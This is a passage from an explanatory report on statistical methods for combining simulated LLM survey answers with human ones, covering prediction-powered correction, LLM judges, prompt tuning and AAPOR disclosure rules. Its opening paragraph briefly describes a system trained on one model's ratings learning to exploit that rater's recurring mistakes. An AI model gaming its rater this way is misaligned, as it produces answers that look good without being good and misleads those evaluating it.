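Replacing many human raters with one model also makes rating errors easier to exploit. An answer that fools one person may not fool another, but a system trained to get high ratings from a single model can learn to exploit that model's recurring mistakes. The risk is probably greater when the system and the rating model come from the same developer, since such models tend to share errors.

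Posner and Saran suggest a compromise for the courts, in which AI would decide minor disputes that call for a mechanical application of rules, and human judges would review its decisions. Having humans review a model's decisions is also an obvious way to oversee AI systems, but it depends on the reviewers noticing when the model is wrong. Recchia and colleagues' participants often failed to notice, even after 20 minutes of research.

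## Combining simulated answers with human ones

Simulated respondents that match people in one study often fail to match them in another, so a researcher who wants to use them needs a reason to trust their answers in her own study. Hullman and colleagues distinguish two approaches. She can argue that the model is close enough to people, usually because it matched them on something similar, and use its answers unchanged. Or she can ask some real people the same questions, measure the model's error and correct for it.

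### Is close enough good enough?

Some researchers assume only that a model that matched people in one version of a game will still match them when the number of rounds changes. Binz and colleagues (2025) go much further, claiming that a model they trained on data from psychology experiments can simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

Hullman and colleagues, drawing on Ludwig and colleagues (2025), set out conditions for safely using simulated answers unchanged. There must be no leakage, and leakage is hard to rule out for commercial models. The model's errors must also be unrelated to what the researcher is comparing, such as political parties or experimental treatments. Checking this requires people's answers to the new questions, which would leave little need for the simulated ones.

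They accept uncorrected simulation for exploratory work, such as choosing which of many possible experiments to run on people. To test a hypothesis about people, they recommend correcting the model with human answers.

### The correction, step by step

Suppose a pollster simulates 10,000 adults who represent a city, and 60% of them support a new tram line. She also asks 200 real adults, drawn at random from the same city, and simulates each of those 200 with the same model and prompt. Among the 200, 50% of the real people support the tram, compared with 58% of their simulated versions. Statisticians call the following correction prediction-powered inference:

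corrected average = simulated average overall + average of (human answer − simulated answer) among the people asked

In this case, the corrected estimate is 60 + (50 − 58), or 52%.

The same sum can be rearranged as 50 + (60 − 58) = 52, which shows why the estimate differs from the real people's 50%. Simulated support was slightly lower among the 200 (58%) than in the whole city (60%), which suggests that the random draw happened to include too many opponents. The correction therefore raises the human result by two points.

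A bias that shifts all the model's answers equally doesn't affect the corrected estimate. If the model had put everybody's support 10 points higher, its overall figure would have been 70% and its figure for the 200 would have been 68%, so the corrected estimate would still be 52%.

The two-point adjustment is only as good as the model's ability to tell supporters from opponents. The pollster can therefore multiply it by a weight, λ:

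corrected average = human average + λ × (simulated average overall − simulated average among the people asked)

With a very large number of simulated answers, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the n people. Write σ for the standard deviation of the human answers, s for that of the simulated ones, and r for the correlation between the two across people. The variance of the estimate is then:

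(σ² − 2λrσs + λ²s²) ÷ n

The variance is smallest when λ = rσ ÷ s, where it equals σ²(1 − r²) ÷ n. A survey without simulation would need n ÷ (1 − r²) people to be equally precise.

| Correlation (r) | What 200 people are worth | Width of the uncertainty range, compared with no simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 267 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 392 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 44% |

The digital twins' answers in the 19-study test had a correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they simulated, so adding them to a survey of 200 would improve its precision about as much as interviewing eight more people. Verasight paid about $4.50 each for its 15,000 interviews, and at that price eight more would cost about $36.

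Omitting the weight can make the estimate less precise than using the human answers alone. If the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones and r is 0.2, the unweighted estimate from 200 people is only as precise as an estimate from 125 people without simulated answers. The best weight in that case is 0.2, which would make the tram estimate 50.4% instead of 52%.

This formula uses the correlation across individual people's answers to one question. The correlations of 0.85 and above between simulated and real treatment effects are calculated across whole experiments, so they can't be used in it.

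### What has to be true

**The people surveyed must represent the population that the model simulates**, so the pollster must either draw them at random or weight their answers properly. The correction removes the model's bias but leaves any bias in the survey, so if tram supporters are more willing to answer surveys, the corrected figure will be too high.

The model must also not have learned from the answers used to correct it. If the pollster tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that best fits her 200 people, the gap between the model's answers and human ones will be smaller for those people than for the rest of the city. This requirement is weaker than the one for using uncorrected answers, because it doesn't matter if the model has memorised other studies.

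Researchers need enough human answers to measure the gap between them and the simulated ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that formulas of this kind worked well in simulations unless there were fewer than about 20 human answers. Even with more, the method guarantees only that estimates are right on average in large samples. Hullman and colleagues warn that researchers often overlook this limit.

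A correction for the whole population can make the estimate for a group worse. Suppose the model overstates men's support by 16 points and gets women's exactly right. The average gap is 8 points, and subtracting 8 from everyone leaves women's support 8 points too low. In a study of real data by Krsteski and colleagues (2025), cited in Tigre and Souto's *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), an overall correction increased the bias for women by 58.5%. A pollster who wants separate figures for men and women has to measure the gap in each group.

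### Gains in real surveys

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the correction on 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on opinions and one on health. They used more than three million real census records instead of simulated citizens. These records list details such as age, education and income, but not opinions or health, so language models and conventional statistical models predicted the missing answers from those details.

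For estimates of averages, the conventional models improved precision as much as adding 7% to 12% more respondents would have. The best language models gave a gain of less than 3%. The largest gains from any method were about 35%, for questions such as how people rate their own health, which depends heavily on age and income. Gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients, such as the difference between men and women after adjusting for age and education.

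Earlier attempts had similar results. In one that Hullman and colleagues describe, 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas combined with 100,000 simulated ones were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. Another, which started from 100 human answers, gained up to 14%.

Language models have an advantage when a question is new, because a conventional model needs human answers to learn from. In Wei and Zhu's test on self-rated health, a conventional model trained on 100 answers reached a correlation of 0.33 with people's real answers. GPT-5-mini reached 0.44 without training on the question, and the conventional model needed roughly 1,000 answers to match it.

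Simulated answers may help more in experiments. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used models' predictions to reduce the chance differences between treatment groups. In the best setting, this improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more participants would. By the formula above, such a gain requires a correlation of about 0.58, far higher than digital twins have usually achieved on new questions. Language models can also read material that is hard for a conventional model to use, such as participants' written answers.

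### Human ratings for some, model ratings for all

The same idea works when models rate the output of AI systems. Developers often compare a model's ratings with those of a few experts, find that they agree well enough, and then use only the model's. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes keeping the human ratings in the final estimate. A model rates every item, and people rate a random selection. Kim then corrects the model's average for all items by adding the average human-minus-model difference in that selection.

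The evaluator decides which items people rate, so she knows each item's chance of selection. This removes the survey version's greatest weakness, which is that people choose whether to answer.

Kim also calculates how many human ratings a study needs. Let n* be the number that would be enough without a model, N the number of items the model rates, and n the number people rate. The requirement is:

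N ÷ n* − 1 = (N ÷ n − 1) × (1 − r²)

Suppose 200 human ratings would be enough without a model, and r² is 0.7. If the model rates 2,000 items, people need to rate only 65. If it rates 400, they need to rate 93. The number of human ratings needed can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.7), or 60, however many items the model rates. When r² is only 0.1, model ratings replace few human ones. If 100 human ratings would be enough without a model, people still need to rate 95 items when the model rates 200, and 92 when it rates 400.

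Models may predict human ratings well on one aspect of quality and badly on another. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It makes sense to have experts rate more items where the model predicts their ratings badly. In Kim's example, a model rates 500 items of each of two types, with an r² of 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The design that needs the fewest human ratings has people rate 33 items of the first type and 61 of the second. That makes 94 ratings, a small saving over the roughly 101 needed if people rate the same share of each type. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) applies the same principle to whole questionnaires, using earlier surveys to predict which questions will need the most human answers.

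These calculations rely on a value of r² from earlier data. If a small pilot overestimates r², the study will collect too few human ratings. The design also estimates what the experts would have said on average, so any bias they share will remain in the estimate.

### Trust, correct or walk away

Tigre and Souto turn these ideas into rules for companies that simulate their customers. A simulated panel can go wrong by including the wrong mix of people, such as too many young city-dwellers, or by misrepresenting how those people would answer. Reweighting the panel can fix the mix but not the answers.

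They propose three checks, starting with the cheapest:

| Check | Go ahead | Walk away |
|---|---|---|
| After reweighting to match real customers, how much of the panel still carries useful weight? | Over 10% | Under 1% |
| Do different models rank the customer groups alike? | Rank correlation over 0.80 | Under 0.50 |
| When simulated answers rise by one point, how far do real ones rise? | 0.5 to 1.5 points in every group | Outside that range |

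Only the last check requires human answers. A company can abandon a simulation without running it, but Tigre and Souto don't consider the first two checks enough to trust one. That is sensible, because models share many errors and can produce the same wrong ranking.

In their worked example, a company surveys 200 customers about a new cleaning product. The slope in the last check is 1.12 for young urban women (trust), 0.73 for suburban men aged 35 to 44 (correct) and 0.48 for rural women over 55 (walk away). The cut-offs for these verdicts are rough defaults, and Tigre and Souto don't apply them consistently. In a summary table, they reserve walking away for slopes with the wrong sign. The slope also doesn't reveal a constant error. A panel that overstated everyone's interest in the product by 20 points could still have a perfect slope of 1, so a company should compare the averages as well.

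Their conditions for correcting a panel are stricter than those for trusting one. The company needs a list of everyone it invited to the human survey, including those who didn't reply, with recorded details and a simulated answer for each person. It can then estimate which customers tend to reply and adjust for that. The adjustment works only if, among customers with the same recorded details, whether they reply is unrelated to the answer they would give.

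Tigre and Souto tested the correction both when that condition holds and when it fails. In simulated data where it held, the error in the corrected average stayed below 0.03 as long as either the model of who replies or the model of what they answer was right. Even then, some of the 95% uncertainty ranges contained the true value only 88% of the time. When replying depended on the answer itself, the error rose to about 0.23, and the ranges almost never contained the true value.

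The correction can make an accurate estimate worse when the people who reply to a survey differ from those who don't. Suppose half of a company's customers would buy a product, but 30% of those buyers reply to the survey and only 10% of the others do. Buyers then make up 75% of the replies. If the simulation correctly estimates that 50% of customers would buy, but doesn't predict which ones, the correction would change the estimate to 75%.

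### Tuning a simulation

Before correcting simulated answers, a researcher has to choose a model, a prompt and settings. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much four such choices matter: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, how much demographic detail the persona contains, and whether the model answers the questions one at a time or together. Cummins used each of the 252 resulting combinations to simulate the same 85 people on two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve in life and one about gut feelings toward Black and white Americans.

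Among the real people, the two scores correlated at 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.71. The closest, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, with detailed personas and one question at a time. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 changed the correlation to 0.00.

Some of this variation is chance. The 232 samples that gave a usable result had only 85 simulated people each, so even if they were all equally good, their results would typically range from about −0.1 to 0.5. The real figure is also uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.05 to 0.45. But chance can't easily explain the whole observed range, which is consistent with the even wider range Vaccaro found across 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment.

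Cummins found limited support for choosing the best combination on one questionnaire and using it for others. Combinations that ranked people more accurately on one of the two questionnaires tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.40. But how well a combination matched the spread of answers on one questionnaire barely predicted how well it matched the spread on the other (0.12, which could be chance). Combinations that ranked people better also had slightly larger errors in the correlation between the questionnaires, if Cummins coded the scores as described. A pollster who tunes a prompt to reproduce presidential approval therefore has little reason to expect the same prompt to work for opinions on zoning.

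Correction makes a poor choice of settings less harmful. With a suitable weight, a bad prompt makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the researcher chose the prompt without looking at the human answers used for the correction. She could set some people aside for tuning, but that leaves fewer for the correction. If she uses 50 of her 200 people to choose a prompt, the remaining 150 combined with simulated answers give a more precise estimate than all 200 alone only if r is above 0.5. Wei and Zhu describe a less wasteful method for conventional models that researchers could adapt to prompts. They divide the sample into parts and predict each part's answers with a model fitted to the others, so every answer can be used for both fitting and correction.

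For researchers who have no human answers, Cummins recommends plotting the results of every reasonable combination instead of reporting one.

### When the human answers aren't human

Every method in this section depends on the human answers being genuine. Suppose that 40 of the pollster's 200 respondents had a chatbot fill in the survey, and that the chatbot gave the same answers as the simulated versions of those respondents. Apparent human support for the tram would rise from 50% to 51.6%, and the corrected estimate from 52% to 53.6%. The chatbot's answers would also raise the correlation between the human and simulated answers, which would make the less accurate estimate look more precise.

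Ivetta and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which about 34% of people used AI tools to help answer survey questions. That figure could include people who only had a chatbot polish the wording of their own answers, so it doesn't show how many let a chatbot decide what to answer.

The risk depends on how the pollster finds respondents. Anyone can sign up for opt-in surveys, which often pay a small amount. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five automated accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day for $1 apiece, could make $30,000 a month. Pew chooses the members of its own panel at random and allows each of them one account. They take fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so someone cheating would earn around $22 a month. A randomly chosen panel costs more per answer, but a small, reliable sample is the better basis for a correction because the method can't make up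 for false human answers.

### Testing questions before people see them

Simulated answers can also help researchers decide which questions to include in a survey. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, published in November 2026, tested this on an annual survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. The researchers built a digital twin of each of the 1,271 people who had answered in 2025, using their demographic details and 258 earlier answers. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey. The researchers registered its predictions in July 2026, before 1,161 residents answered the same questions.

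The researchers predicted how the questions would rank by average answer, by variance and by differences between groups. A questionnaire designer can use such rankings to drop questions nearly everyone would answer the same way. To find out how accurate a ranking could be, they also split the real respondents into random halves and compared the two.

| Basis of the ranking | Simulation and people | One half of the people and the other |
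|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The simulation met the registered standards for four of the six rankings but not for variance or ideology. The ideology result is weak evidence against the simulation, because conservatives and liberals barely differed on these mostly local questions. The failure on variance matters more, since variance is the most direct measure of whether a question divides people at all. Training the model further on 100 people's earlier answers raised the correlation for variance to about 0.44.

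Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model could have seen those results. Leaving out those questions raised the correlation for average answers to 0.80, which suggests that the model did not succeed by recalling the results. A coding error had discarded some valid simulated answers from the registered predictions. The table uses the corrected predictions. With the predictions as registered, the employment result would have missed the required standard.

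The simulated percentages were often far off even where the rankings were good. The model predicted that 85% of residents walked somewhere a few times a week, but 16% said they did. It predicted that 4% would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the real figure was 56%. Every simulated resident said they never cycled.

The researchers suggest using the rankings to shortlist questions, then testing those questions on people. They haven't yet shown that this leads to better questionnaires. The twins also drew on the 258 earlier answers, an unusually rich source of information that the designer of a new survey would not have.

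### Telling readers what is simulated

In June 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its professional code, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), to cover simulated respondents. Under the amended code, only human beings count as participants. Researchers must label simulated cases and may not describe AI-generated data as a "poll" or "survey". If a sample mixes people and simulated respondents, researchers must make clear to readers that not all of them were human. They must also report the number of human responses, explain how they generated the simulated ones, and state how people checked the AI's work.

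A month earlier, an AAPOR task force had published *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), which gives more detailed advice on human oversight and disclosure. AAPOR expects everyone in the field to follow its code, but it can investigate complaints only about work within its jurisdiction, and many companies selling simulated audiences are not traditional pollsters.

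It is less clear what to call a corrected estimate. AAPOR uses the word "survey" for data that come primarily from people. The tram estimate uses 10,000 simulated answers and only 200 human ones, but it would be useless without the human ones. Wei and Zhu suggest that analysts publish the human-only result beside the corrected one. Readers would then see that the simulation moved the tram figure from 50% to 52%. The pollster should also publish r, the correlation between simulated and human answers. At an r of 0.2, the study is about as informative as a survey of 208 people, although "200 people and 10,000 simulated respondents" sounds like a very large study.
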